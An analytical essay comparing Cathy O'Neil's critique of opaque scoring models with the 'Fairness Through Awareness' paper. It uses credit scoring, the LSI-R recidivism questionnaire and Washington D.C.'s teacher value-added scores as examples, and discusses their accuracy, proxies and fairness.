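# Scoring systems and inequality: Cathy O'Neil's critique and "fairness through awareness"

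## Scores, and the two critiques of them

A score is a number that an institution computes from data about a person and uses to decide how to treat that person. Lenders score people who want credit, employers and insurers score applicants, and judges in some American states consult a score for the risk of reoffending before sentencing. Two well-known criticisms of the practice came from people who build such mathematics. Cathy O'Neil (2016), in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, argued that many scores are secret, affect enormous numbers of people and do harm, especially to the poor. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel, proposed a mathematical condition for fair decisions, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar chances of each outcome.

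### From an application to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a car loan. The bank collects data about her, mostly from her application form and credit reports. Capital One names the same sources when it explains how it assesses applicants. A formula uses the data to estimate how likely she is to default, say 8 percent, and the bank converts that estimate into a score, say 652, on a scale where higher means safer. The bank then applies a cut-off to decide whether to lend. If it lends only to applicants who score 660 or above, it refuses her. The cut-off depends on what the bank wants. A lower one brings in more borrowers but also more defaults, and a bank looking for customers might have lent to her on the same data.

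The target of this score, the outcome it is meant to predict, is repayment. Next year's repayments can't be observed today, so the formula has to use other information, some of it much more directly related to repayment than the rest. The FICO score, which the mathematician Earl Isaac and the engineer Bill Fair devised in the 1950s, used the borrower's own debts and bill-paying record. A postcode is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that no one has measured directly, in this case the applicant's reliability. O'Neil separates the two kinds of data by whose behaviour they describe, since late payments are the applicant's own behaviour, while a postcode's default rate mostly reflects that of the neighbours. She grants that proxies often work, because people who live or shop alike tend to resemble one another. Lenders and advertisers like proxies in large part because they often work.

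Lenders may not use certain characteristics in their decisions, whether or not those characteristics are predictive. A protected group is one whose members a law or other rule shields from discrimination, such as a group defined by race or sex. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, lists the prohibited characteristics for American credit cards in its guide *What information is a card issuer not allowed to base decisions on*: age, sex, marital status, race, color, religion and national origin. The ban applies to interest rates and credit limits as well as to approval decisions.

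Fairness to such a group is harder to define than the ban suggests. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to the bank, and that 60 from the first group and 30 from the second reach 660. Any two applicants with the same score got the same answer. If the score captures what matters for repaying a loan, the bank has satisfied individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the task should receive similar treatment. It has not achieved statistical parity, the condition that each outcome is equally common in the groups compared, since it approved 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. The bank could lower the second group's cut-off until 60 of its members passed, but it would then refuse an applicant from the first group with 655 points and approve one from the second with 640. Dwork described the same problem for colleges in Quanta Magazine's *How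 to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), saying that a single threshold cannot deliver fairness between groups that perform very differently on a standardized test.

### The authors, and who came first

O'Neil had worked in the industry herself. She earned a doctorate at Harvard with a thesis in algebraic number theory, held a tenure-track post at Barnard College, and then left for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. She had been there little more than a year when the markets collapsed in the autumn of 2008, and the crash convinced her that mathematics was contributing to the world's problems. She quit the fund in early 2011, joined an e-commerce start-up as a data scientist, began a blog called MathBabe and took part in the Occupy Wall Street protests. Her new work troubled her too, because, as she told the Los Angeles Times in December 2016, the tailored advertising she was helping to build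 had given for-profit colleges a way to find vulnerable single black mothers and load them with debt. By the time of that interview she had founded a firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, to check other people's algorithms for fairness, but it had no clients yet.

Five computer scientists wrote "Fairness Through Awareness." Dwork and Reingold worked at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, Hardt at IBM's Almaden laboratory, and Pitassi and Zemel at the University of Toronto. Dwork was already famous for differential privacy, a set of techniques that let researchers learn from a database without being able to tell whether any particular person is in it. She told Quanta Magazine that she had wanted a new problem with some social purpose. She expected algorithms to choose the advertisements people see, screen college applicants and help decide who gets loans. She did not foresee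 how widely employers would use them to screen job candidates.

*Fairness Through Awareness* is dated 30 November 2011 and was published in 2012, four years before O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), so it cannot be a reply to the book. The order is easy to get backwards because the book reached far more readers and journalists have since used it to introduce the paper. O'Neil had already attacked what she called e-scores in August 2012, in *The death spiral of modeling e-scores* on mathbabe. She wrote that companies were gathering addresses, searches, purchases and clicks to work out how much each person was worth to an advertiser, a card company or an insurer, and described the result as an internet version of the credit score without the regulation. The book and the paper respond to the same commercial practices, and the paper opens with nearly the same example O'Neil uses,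 of card companies that size up visitors as soon as they arrive on a site.

### The cards Capital One showed its visitors

Dwork and her co-authors took their motivating example from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal report, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, about a New York company called [x+1]. When someone opened Capital One's credit-card page, [x+1] scanned the information passing between the visitor's computer and the site, without the visitor typing anything, and used another firm's service to find the ZIP code where the computer was. It then used data from the market-research company Nielsen to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups, looked for similar Capital One customers and guessed which cards to display. [x+1] said it could analyze thousands of pieces of information about a user in a fifth of a second. The group label serves the same purpose as the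 652 in the loan example, though it is not strictly a number.

The Journal asked eight people to try it. [x+1] placed Carrie Isaac, a young mother in Colorado Springs, in a segment named "White Picket Fences", with a median household income of $53,901. Capital One showed her some of its least generous cards, the ones for people with "average" credit. She thought the description fair. [x+1] placed Thomas Burney, a Colorado building contractor, in "God's Country", where the median income was $86,724 and the typical age 35 to 54. Capital One showed him a card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of zero. Burney was 28 and earned less than [x+1] had predicted. The offer suited him because his credit was excellent, but it had been chosen using other people's incomes.

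Dwork and colleagues saw a risk of steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told the Journal that suggesting a card was lawful but could break the law if minorities with solid credit ended up paying higher rates as a result. Capital One replied that it did not use [x+1] in lending decisions and that visitors could apply for any card they liked. The Journal also reported that [x+1] used databases of browsing history for some clients but not for Capital One, a distinction the paper does not mention. Eight volunteers are too few to show whether minority visitors got worse offers, and neither the newspaper nor the paper claimed that they did. The example shows that a bank could sort people in this way before they applied for anything, so someone it sorted badly would have had no refusal to complain about.

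### Why deleting race or sex fails

[x+1] also said in its defence that none of its credit-card services used data on gender, ethnicity or age. The paper calls this approach "fairness through blindness", the idea that a formula cannot discriminate if the protected characteristic is removed from its data.

Deleting the field that records membership of a protected group fails because other data can still reveal it, which is called a redundant encoding. "Fairness Through Awareness" gives the example of Facebook. If a company removed the entries in which users state their sex and whether they are interested in men or women, the remaining data would almost certainly still show which men are gay. The paper cites a 2009 study by Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, known as "Gaydar", that looked at the sexual preferences of a man's male friends and found a threshold for predicting whether he was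 interested in men himself. The paper calls the study "somewhat informal", but its argument does not require the study to be very accurate, since a formula can combine many such clues from months or years of someone's online activity. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. A program that searches past data for whatever predicts default will pick up a combination of shops, websites and streets that tracks race, because the combination improves the prediction.

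One of the Journal's volunteers had roughly this experience. Teresa Britton of Greensboro, North Carolina, a white woman with a black husband, bristled at Nielsen's suggestion that she might buy rap music and read the hip-hop magazine *Vibe*. Nobody established why her segment was associated with rap and *Vibe*, and [x+1] answered that the segments were broad and did not apply to individuals. Still, she felt stereotyped even though the company had used no ethnicity data.

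Redlining is a form of the same thing that long predates the web. The paper takes its definition from the historian D. Bradford Hunt, who describes "arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods", generally because the residents are poor or people of color. A bank can discriminate by race without recording it, by refusing every applicant from a largely black district. The paper adds a wider version in which the protected group need not be a majority of the district. If a group makes up 10 percent of a city and 25 percent of one neighborhood, a lender that stops lending in the neighborhood turns away the group at a higher rate than everyone else, yet can truthfully say that three quarters of the people it refused belonged to other groups.

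O'Neil reached the same conclusion through teaching. When she discusses ethics with data scientists, she asks whether an e-score should use race, and they say no. She then asks about ZIP code, which seems harmless to them until they see that using it writes past injustice into the model. Her strongest example is the LSI–R, a questionnaire that many American states use to estimate the risk that a convict will reoffend. It does not ask about race, which would be illegal, but it asks when the prisoner first had dealings with the police. O'Neil writes that answers like this make the question about race "almost superfluous". She cites civil-liberties figures showing that in New York, black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the population but 40.6 percent of police stop-and-frisk checks, and that more than 90 percent of the people stopped were innocent.

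O'Neil praises the FICO score for being colorblind, but her reason is that Fair and Isaac replaced gossip and family connections with the borrower's own record of paying bills. The score was an improvement because it used more relevant data. Leaving out race would have done little if the banker's opinion of the applicant's church had still counted.

Blindness to group membership has a second fault, which gave the paper its title. In the paper's scenario, with numbers added here for illustration, there are 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and half of each group is talented. In the majority, the talented students study finance and the rest study engineering; in the minority, it is the reverse. A firm that knows only the majority's habits hires all the finance students, 450 from the majority and 50 from the minority. It achieves statistical parity, since it hires half of each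 group, and 90 percent of its hires are talented. But it misses every talented minority student because it ignores which group each student belongs to. To see that a minority engineering student resembles a majority finance student, the firm has to know about both cultures.

"Fairness Through Awareness" attributes the "awareness" in its title to the measure of similarity between people that its fairness condition uses. Dwork later explained the word as "cross-cultural awareness". The two explanations are compatible, since a measure that ignored the minority's customs would rate the talented engineer as similar to the wrong people.

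This is in tension with the rule that a lender may not base decisions on race or sex. In an interview excerpted by The Living Library, Dwork conceded that using sensitive information for the sake of fairness may seem counterintuitive, when the instinct is to hide it. "Fairness Through Awareness" deals with the risk by splitting the work between two parties. The vendor, the paper's term for whoever wants people classified, may say which outcomes it prefers for whom. A data owner, whom everyone is supposed to trust, holds the sensitive information and does the classifying. In the credit-card example, the vendor is Capital One and the data owner is [x+1].

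## O'Neil's test for a harmful model: opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil objects only to scoring models that people can't see into, that hurt the people they score, and that reach a great many of them. She calls these models weapons of math destruction, or WMDs. At the end of her first chapter, she gives three questions for identifying them: whether the model is opaque or even invisible to the person it describes, whether it works against that person's interest, and whether it can grow.

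O'Neil treats opacity as a matter of degree. A visitor to a website may not know that a model exists. A prisoner may know that someone is assessing him but not why, and a loan applicant who has seen her score may not know how the bank calculated it. O'Neil compares an opaque model to an usher at an open-air concert who forbids people to sit in the first ten rows. The rule seems unreasonable until he explains that the rows are for people in wheelchairs. Companies often defend their secrecy by calling the formula a "secret sauce", and prison officials keep the rules secret because inmates who knew them would game them. O'Neil argues that in both cases secrecy makes it harder to find out whether a model is doing damage.

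Scale matters to O'Neil because a mistake by one lender does limited harm, but if landlords and employers use the same model, the same person can be denied an apartment and a job because of its mistake.

### "Opinions embedded in mathematics"

O'Neil defines a model as an abstract representation of some process. It need not involve a computer, and she keeps one in her head for cooking the family dinner. Its inputs are the food in the kitchen, her time and energy, and what she knows of everyone's tastes. In her lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2017 debate about algorithms, she adds that she leaves ramen noodles and sprinkles off her list of ingredients and counts a dinner as a success if her children ate their vegetables. The children might instead want ice cream at every meal, and the North Korean government might look for the cheapest menu that kept the family from starving.

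O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics" because somebody chooses which data to use and what counts as success before any calculation begins. Cooks who make these choices differently can disagree about what to serve for dinner, even if their arithmetic is correct.

Such choices are harder when a mistake can ruin someone. O'Neil describes a group in California that had too few caseworkers to follow up every report of a child in danger, so it wanted to predict which reports needed a visit. The state may take a child from its parents if the model flags an innocent family, and abuse continues if the model clears a guilty one. Before anyone can train the model, somebody has to decide how many innocent families it may flag for each abused child it would otherwise miss. O'Neil thinks the data scientist should translate that decision into code but should not make it.

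Her example of an agency that neglected the question is Australia's Department of Human Services, which introduced an automated system to recover welfare overpayments. The system assumed that people earned the same amount all year, which many did not. The department went from sending 20,000 letters a year to 20,000 a month. In O'Neil's view, it had set out to save money and paid little attention to false accusations.

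O'Neil concludes from cases like these that no algorithm is morally neutral. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied in the same Cato Unbound debate that a program for playing checkers raises no moral question, and that an algorithm, like a hammer, has moral weight only when someone uses it. He is right about checkers, but an institution computes a score to decide how to treat people, so someone always has to choose the target and decide which errors are worse.

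O'Neil also writes that whether a model works is a matter of opinion, which is only partly true. Someone has to choose what the model should predict. But once a bank has chosen repayment, whether the score predicts it is a question of fact, and the bank can check by seeing who repays, at least among the people it lent to.

### Baseball and the prison questionnaire

O'Neil's example of a healthy model comes from baseball. In August 1946 Ted Williams hit three home runs against the Cleveland Indians in the first game of a doubleheader. For the second game, Lou Boudreau, Cleveland's player-manager, moved his fielders towards right field, where Williams usually hit the ball, and they caught more of his line drives. Teams now adjust their fielders' positions for nearly every batter, using records of where he has hit every ball in his career.

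Anyone can look up baseball statistics. They record balls, strikes and hits, which relate directly to what teams want to predict, so there is little need for proxies. Statisticians can see where they went wrong from the twelve or thirteen games played each day from April to October. The models are built to help teams win, which the players also want, even if they dispute their own ratings when their contracts come up.

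O'Neil puts the LSI–R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a questionnaire about convicts, at the other extreme. She argued that its questions reveal race almost as well as asking about it would. *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*, a profile from the US government's Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, describes a proprietary tool from 1995 that requires an interview and takes 30 to 45 minutes. O'Neil accepts that some of the questions are relevant, such as the one about earlier convictions, but objects to those about a prisoner's family, friends and neighborhood. If a prosecutor brought up the criminal record of a defendant's brother, she writes, a decent defense lawyer would object and a serious judge would agree. She did not know how much these answers counted, but thought that "any weight above zero is unreasonable."

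The weights are now public for at least one state. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has posted the *Idaho LSI-R Scoring Guide* (2015), which explains how to turn an interview into a score. Each of the 54 items can add at most one point of risk. O'Neil had written that answers closely correlated with reoffending earned more points, but Idaho doesn't give them extra weight. The items overlap, though, so some facts about a person count several times.

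| Fact about the person | Points of risk in Idaho |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 4 |
| Three or more earlier adult convictions | 3 |
| Homeless | 2 |
| A close relative with a criminal record | 1 |
| Both parents dead | 1 |
| Food stamps or unemployment benefits in the past year | 1 |
| Has ever seen a mental-health professional | 1 |
| Considers the sentence unfair | 1 |

Unemployment adds four points because an interviewer who marks someone as out of work must also give him the worst rating for performance at work, relations with colleagues and relations with the boss. So a man gets more points for having no job than for having three earlier convictions. A man whose parents are both dead gets a point, however loving they were, on the reasoning that the item measures the support he has now. An unemployed man who lives on food stamps gets a point for relying on assistance, but one whose parents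 pay his rent does not, because money from relatives doesn't count as assistance.

These rules support O'Neil's complaint better than some of her own examples do. The guide gives a reason for every item, and the reasons may be sound as predictions, since work does provide social ties. But losing his job or his parents does not make a man guiltier of the crime for which a judge is sentencing him.

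Her argument about stop-and-frisk is weaker. Idaho counts police contact before age 16 only if it resulted from a crime, truancy, breaking curfew or running away, so a groundless search should add no points. Still, officers who patrol a district heavily will catch more of its truants. An interviewer may also take frequent police presence as a sign of a high-crime neighborhood, which adds another point, although the guide warns that poverty alone is not evidence of one.

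Idaho corrects its predictions much more slowly than a baseball team does. A state law, *Information regarding prisoners to be secured*, requires officials to check the accuracy of the risk assessment they use for parole at least every five years. Some delay is unavoidable, since it can take years to learn whether a released prisoner has reoffended.

O'Neil counted at least 24 states that used the LSI–R, relying mostly on documents published by their corrections departments. She notes that Rhode Island used it only to pick prisoners for programs to reduce reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado consulted the scores at sentencing. Raher (2017), reviewing her book for the Prison Policy Initiative in *Automated Justice*, cites a ProPublica report that nine states used risk scores to determine sentences.

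The LSI–R questionnaire is still in use. Idaho Department of Correction's *Community Gap Analysis* (2026) lists 8,773 people on probation or parole whose LSI–R scores put them at moderate or high risk, 38.5 percent of everyone under supervision. *Level of Service Suite*, a brochure from the publisher, MHS, counts 195 organizations in North America that use either the LSI–R or its successor, the LS/CMI. Because that figure counts organizations and combines the two tools, it can't be used to tell whether the LSI–R has spread since O'Neil's book came out in 2016. MHS's product page for the older tool, *Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, advises customers to consider buying the newer one. Minnesota, one of O'Neil's 24 states, was using the LS/CMI before the book came out, since *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* draws on 131,899 assessments from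 2012 to 2022.

### Why the poor suffer most

O'Neil writes that the privileged "are processed more by people, the masses by machines," and her main explanation is cost. Scoring another thousand people with an existing model is cheap, which appeals to organizations that must judge many people on a small budget. A fast-food chain or a cash-strapped urban school district will rely on a model, while an elite law firm or an exclusive private school will read recommendations and meet the applicant.

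Some models also exist to find people in trouble. In a 2016 Harvard Gazette interview, *Don't trust that algorithm*, O'Neil said that the owners of algorithms often define success as profit, which need not benefit the people they score. A payday lender makes money by finding people desperate enough to accept its terms, and its analysts will take rising revenue as proof that their model works. She added that poor people, people of color and people with little time to protect their data are especially exposed, and that data scientists seldom suffer the worst consequences of what they build.

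In the child-abuse example, public records are also likely to contain far more information about a family that has been homeless or on welfare than about a rich one, so more information can count against the poor family in a model before anyone has investigated either family.

These are good reasons to expect a pattern, but O'Neil supports them with cases and does not measure how often rich and poor people face automated decisions. Lenders score rich borrowers too. Personal attention was also not always kinder to the poor. The economist Jason Collins notes in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction* (2017) that O'Neil herself occasionally concedes that the old system included biased judges, job interviews that predicted nothing and bank managers who favored their friends.

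Her cases cover much of ordinary life. Kyle Behm had taken time off from college for mental-health treatment. According to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, he took a personality test when he applied for a part-time job at a large supermarket chain, and did not get an interview. Collins adds that his SAT score was nearly perfect, and that he had the same problem at most employers because so many used the test. In Florida, adults with clean driving records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction.

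O'Neil complained to the Harvard Gazette that peer-to-peer lending sites score borrowers without having to follow the anti-discrimination laws that bind lenders, because the sites only match borrowers with people who have money to lend. Her example from education is the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, which automated its admissions using past decisions and found that the program had picked up the old bias against women and foreigners. She also criticizes maps of predicted crime. As Raher summarizes the argument, police use the maps to send officers to poor neighborhoods, where the officers make more arrests for minor offences, but no comparable program sends them to look for fraud in wealthy suburbs.

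### Where the test draws the line

O'Neil anticipates several objections to her definition. She admits that some prisoners can see their risk scores, though not how their answers produced them. A couple of her WMDs are not yet large, but she expects them to grow and writes, "So I count them." She also admits that these models help some people get into Harvard, find cheap loans or receive shorter prison sentences, but replies that so many others suffer.

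With these allowances, a model can very easily fail the test. Most commercial formulas are at least partly secret, most software could spread, and any model that sorts people will get some of them wrong. The exact formula for the FICO credit score, for example, is a trade secret, lenders across the United States use the score, and it must have kept some reliable people from borrowing. Yet O'Neil praises it because it relies on the borrower's own record. She also praises baseball statistics, for using relevant data and for being constantly corrected. Her three questions cover neither quality, although she relies on both when she compares good models with bad ones. Anyone who wanted to apply the test would also have to ask whether the data describe the person's own conduct and whether anybody finds out when the model is wrong.

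The meaning of damage is also unclear. According to Collins, ZestFinance, a payday lender in the book, typically charges 60 percent less than the industry standard. It does this by looking for every possible clue to reliability, including whether an applicant uses capital letters correctly and has read the terms and conditions. O'Neil objects that poor and uneducated applicants are more likely to make such slips and so to pay more. Collins replies that these applicants are probably still paying less than another payday lender would charge, and that O'Neil leaves out the people who get the cheapest loans. ZestFinance may do very little damage if the word means leaving someone worse off than before, but it does a good deal if the word includes charging people more because they lack schooling.

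By 2026 O'Neil was describing the danger differently. In a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she said that algorithms are terrifying because they are secret, nobody in particular is responsible for their mistakes, and people have no choice about using them. Complexity, in her view, has nothing to do with it. She said recidivism scores, which frightened her most when she wrote the book, are "simple as pie", sometimes just a questionnaire and a total. In the book she had written that only a tiny elite could understand how they worked. Idaho's guide fits her later description much better.

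The new version is also the better test. A user can ignore a bad match from a dating app, even if the app's algorithm is secret and widely used, but a prisoner cannot choose a different parole board. Watney draws a similar contrast, and his strongest example would meet all of O'Neil's criteria. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because proprietary software had rated him "high risk". He asked to examine the software so he could challenge it, and the state's Supreme Court refused. Watney wants governments to publish any algorithm they use to take away someone's civil rights.

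He is less worried about business. He notes that all the concrete harms in O'Neil's Cato Unbound essay came from governments, and that private companies have reputations and competitors to worry about. This argument is strongest when the person being scored is also the customer. Behm took the supermarket's test as a job applicant, and the supermarket had no obvious way to find out that it had lost a good worker.

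### Compared with what?

Both Watney and Collins complain that O'Neil dwells on the mistakes algorithms make and says too little about the mistakes made by the people they replace. Someone wrongly rejected because of a score makes a memorable story, but someone approved because of one never learns that a loan officer would have rejected them for a worse reason. Collins would compare the alternatives directly and choose the better one, while remembering that it may still not be very good.

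Human judges have a poor record. Watney cites evidence that they penalize overweight defendants, respond to how stereotypically African American a defendant's face looks, and let unrelated matters such as football games affect their decisions. He also credits risk-assessment software with helping New Jersey reform bail, after which the jail population fell by 20 percent in six months. But New Jersey changed its whole bail system at once, so the fall doesn't measure the software's effect. Watney claims only that the reform would probably not have happened without the software.

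O'Neil disagrees with her critics less than this suggests. She grants in her book that recidivism models are "by many measures" an improvement, since they make sentences more consistent and less dependent on a judge's mood. She told the Harvard Gazette that she hoped data might one day help courts sentence people in a less racist way. Collins heard her say on a podcast that the answer to a flawed algorithm is not always to go back to the old method, and wished she had said so more often in the book.

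Collins also identifies a flaw in O'Neil's legal argument. Courts exclude evidence about a defendant's family and job when deciding guilt, but they routinely hear it when choosing a sentence. He suspects that her real quarrel is with criminal justice in general. His objection is fair but incomplete, because sentencing hearings and the LSI–R use this information differently. A lawyer who describes a client's hard childhood is usually asking for mercy, while a bad home can only raise the risk score on the LSI–R.

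Collins writes that there is ample evidence that models predict reoffending better than people do, but cites none. The best-known evidence on a related question, who should stay in jail before trial, comes from Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But some judges release many more people than others, so the researchers used the behavior of the additional defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

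In their simulation, a court that followed the program's ranking could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Either change could also have reduced racial disparities. Gains this large make it hard to argue that human judgement is the safe default. But the figures are upper limits from a simulation in which every judge followed the program's advice.

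Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn had found something similar for mortgages in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002). They compared human underwriters with the automated system of Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. The system predicted default more accurately and approved more applicants, especially among groups that lenders had underserved. Freddie Mac had an obvious interest in that result, but the finding contradicts the expectation that automation must be worse for the poor. A critic who wants loan officers to make these decisions again has to justify denying loans to the additional applicants the system approved.

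An institution with better predictions still has to decide what to do with them, though. For *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between spending various periods in jail and being the victim of various crimes. Respondents regarded even a short stay in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that jailing a defendant prevents more harm than it causes only if he poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. A program might therefore rank defendants more accurately than every judge in New York and still provide no good reason to jail those it ranks riskiest.

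In the insurance case, a more accurate model could make things worse. Credit scores help predict both how well people drive and how they will respond to a higher price. An insurer can use them to charge risky drivers more, which many people would accept, or to charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around. Collins points out that nobody can tell from the Florida figures how much of the $1,552 came from each. To the extent that it came from the second, better predictions would raise prices further for drivers who are unlikely to shop around.

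The effects of the LSI–R also depend heavily on how officials use the score. The Idaho Department of Correction reports that 4,558 of the 8,773 people on probation or parole whom the state rated at moderate or high risk received mental-health, addiction or related services in the 2025 fiscal year, at an average cost of $11,935 each. Legislators receive these figures every year to show them how much treatment the state is failing to fund. When O'Neil wrote her book, Idaho judges were using LSI–R scores to help decide how long people should spend in prison.

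## How a score misjudges people and then helps to make itself true

At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the public schools of Washington, D.C., fired 206 teachers for poor performance. One of them was Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School. Her principal and her students' parents thought highly of her, and one evaluation called her "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with." But half of her rating came from a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher has raised students' test results, and her score was very low.

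O'Neil opens *Weapons of Math Destruction* with this story because she thinks two things went wrong. The score misjudged Wysocki, since test results are a noisy proxy for good teaching. The district then acted on the score, which made it look right. O'Neil treats the two problems as one, but a score can be wildly inaccurate without having a lasting effect on anyone, or accurate and still trap the person it describes.

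The district had a good reason to want a numerical measure of teaching. In 2007 only 8 percent of its eighth graders were at grade level in math, and O'Neil accepts that a principal may give a good review to a friend who teaches badly. So in 2009 the chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a rating system called IMPACT. Teachers whose students did well could earn bonuses of up to $8,000, and those with the lowest ratings lost their jobs.

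### How test results became a teacher's score

A consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, calculated the value-added scores. *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (Isenberg and Hock, 2012) describes the method used the year after Wysocki's, which was substantially the same as the method used in Wysocki's year. The model uses each student's math and reading results from the previous spring, along with information about poverty, disability, command of English and attendance, to predict the result the student would have got this year with an average D.C. teacher. A teacher's score is her students' average actual result minus their average predicted result.

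Suppose a sixth-grade math class is expected, given its students' backgrounds, to finish the year five points above the city average. If it does exactly that, the teacher is rated average. A teacher can therefore score well with struggling students or badly with brilliant ones.

A false result last year produces a false prediction this year. Wysocki had been pleased that her new students had done so well in fourth grade. Many came from Barnard Elementary School, which had rated 29 percent of its students advanced readers, five times the district's average. When classes began, she found that many of them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later found an unusual number of erased and corrected answers on the tests at 41 D.C. schools, including Barnard. O'Neil suspects that teachers there had changed the answers because they feared for their jobs or hoped for a bonus.

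The published figures allow an estimate of how much this could have hurt her. On a reading test marked from 0 to 99, each extra point a student scored last year raised the prediction for this year by about 0.6 of a point. If someone had added ten points to the reading results of half the class, the average prediction would have risen by three points (10 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the next teacher's score would have fallen by three. The standard deviation of fifth-grade reading teachers' scores was three points, so an average teacher who had done nothing wrong would have dropped below about five-sixths of her colleagues.

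Mathematica adjusted the earlier test scores for good and bad luck, but that adjustment deals with random error and could not detect whether someone had changed students' answers. A larger class would not have helped either, because the average error from tampering would have been just as large.

Nobody has established how many of Wysocki's students had inflated results, or by how much. Loewus (2012) reports in *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* that more than half of her students came from a school that was still under investigation. Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, the official who had created IMPACT, said such a gap between a teacher's test-based score and her classroom observations was "quite rare" but did not necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. He later called the erasures "suggestive" but not conclusive. O'Neil objects that the district demanded much stronger evidence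 from Wysocki than from the model, and on this point she is surely right. The district could have set the score aside without proving that anyone had cheated.

Some scores were also miscalculated. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that Mathematica's mistakes in the 2012–13 scores gave 22 teachers ratings that were too low and 22 ratings that were too high, affecting a tenth of the 440 teachers with value-added scores. The district had fired one of the affected teachers because of the mistake and was trying to reinstate that teacher.

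O'Neil exaggerates the model's role in other respects. She writes that Mathematica's system labeled Wysocki and 205 others as failures, but Loewus notes that only 12 percent of the district's teachers received an individual value-added score. Most of the 206 probably lost their jobs for other reasons, such as poor classroom observations.

O'Neil also describes the model as a closely guarded corporate secret. In her Cato Unbound essay, she adds that thousands of teachers had heard "it's math, you wouldn't understand it" when they asked about scores like these. But *Design of Value-Added Models for IMPACT and TEAM in DC Public Schools* (Isenberg and Hock 2011) describes the model for Wysocki's own year, and Mathematica's website dates the report to May 2011, before the school year ended. The successor report includes the equations and the weights. The math teacher Sarah Bax had spent months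 asking Kamras for an explanation, and he had told her to wait for a technical report. D.C.'s problem was less that the formula was secret than that nobody would explain it to a teacher and take her objections seriously.

### How much of the score is luck

Even with honest tests and correct arithmetic, a teacher's score would still depend a good deal on chance. A few students sleep badly before the test, others guess well, and in a class of 25 these accidents do not cancel out completely. O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 students, and says that matching the rigor of a search engine would require thousands or even millions.

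Statisticians measure the problem with a number called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between teachers. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025), in *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models*, give the usual formula, which in simpler notation is:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²/n)

Here s is the spread of teachers' true effects, e is the scatter of individual students' results around the results predicted from their teacher and background, and n is the number of students. Reliability runs from 0, when the scores are pure luck, to 1, when luck plays no part. The formula divides e² by n because students' good and bad luck evens out more in a larger class.

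With illustrative values of s = 0.15 and e = 0.6, both measured in standard deviations of students' test results, s² is 0.0225. With 25 students, e²/n is 0.36/25, or 0.0144. The reliability is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0144), or about 0.61, so luck accounts for about 39 percent of the variation in scores.

Suppose a district fired the 5 percent of teachers with the lowest scores of this kind. If true effects and luck both follow bell curves, slightly fewer than half of those fired would really be among the worst 5 percent, but fewer than one in a hundred would be better than average. Most of the teachers fired by mistake would be weak, though not among the very weakest.

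Three classes of 25 students, rather than millions of students, would be enough to raise the reliability to 0.82. With only 15 students, the fewest for which D.C. reported a score, it would be 0.48. D.C. partly allowed for this by pulling each score towards the average, most strongly where there were few students or their results were hard to predict. This makes extreme scores less likely, but it doesn't make up for the lack of information from a small class.

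Most published estimates are lower than 0.61. McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, studied math teachers with at least 15 students in five large Florida school districts. The correlation between a teacher's scores in successive years was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. Random variation in students' results accounted for 30 to 60 percent of the differences between teachers' scores.

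The simple formula understates the problem because it treats a teacher's effect as fixed. McCaffrey and colleagues found that in elementary schools only about half of the variation that was not random noise persisted from year to year. The rest can come from temporary causes, such as a disruptive student or a test that happens to cover the topics a teacher stressed. If noise makes up 40 percent of the variation and half of the remainder is temporary, only 30 percent reflects a lasting effect of the teacher. At that reliability of 0.3, about one in eleven of the teachers in the bottom 5 percent would actually be better than average.

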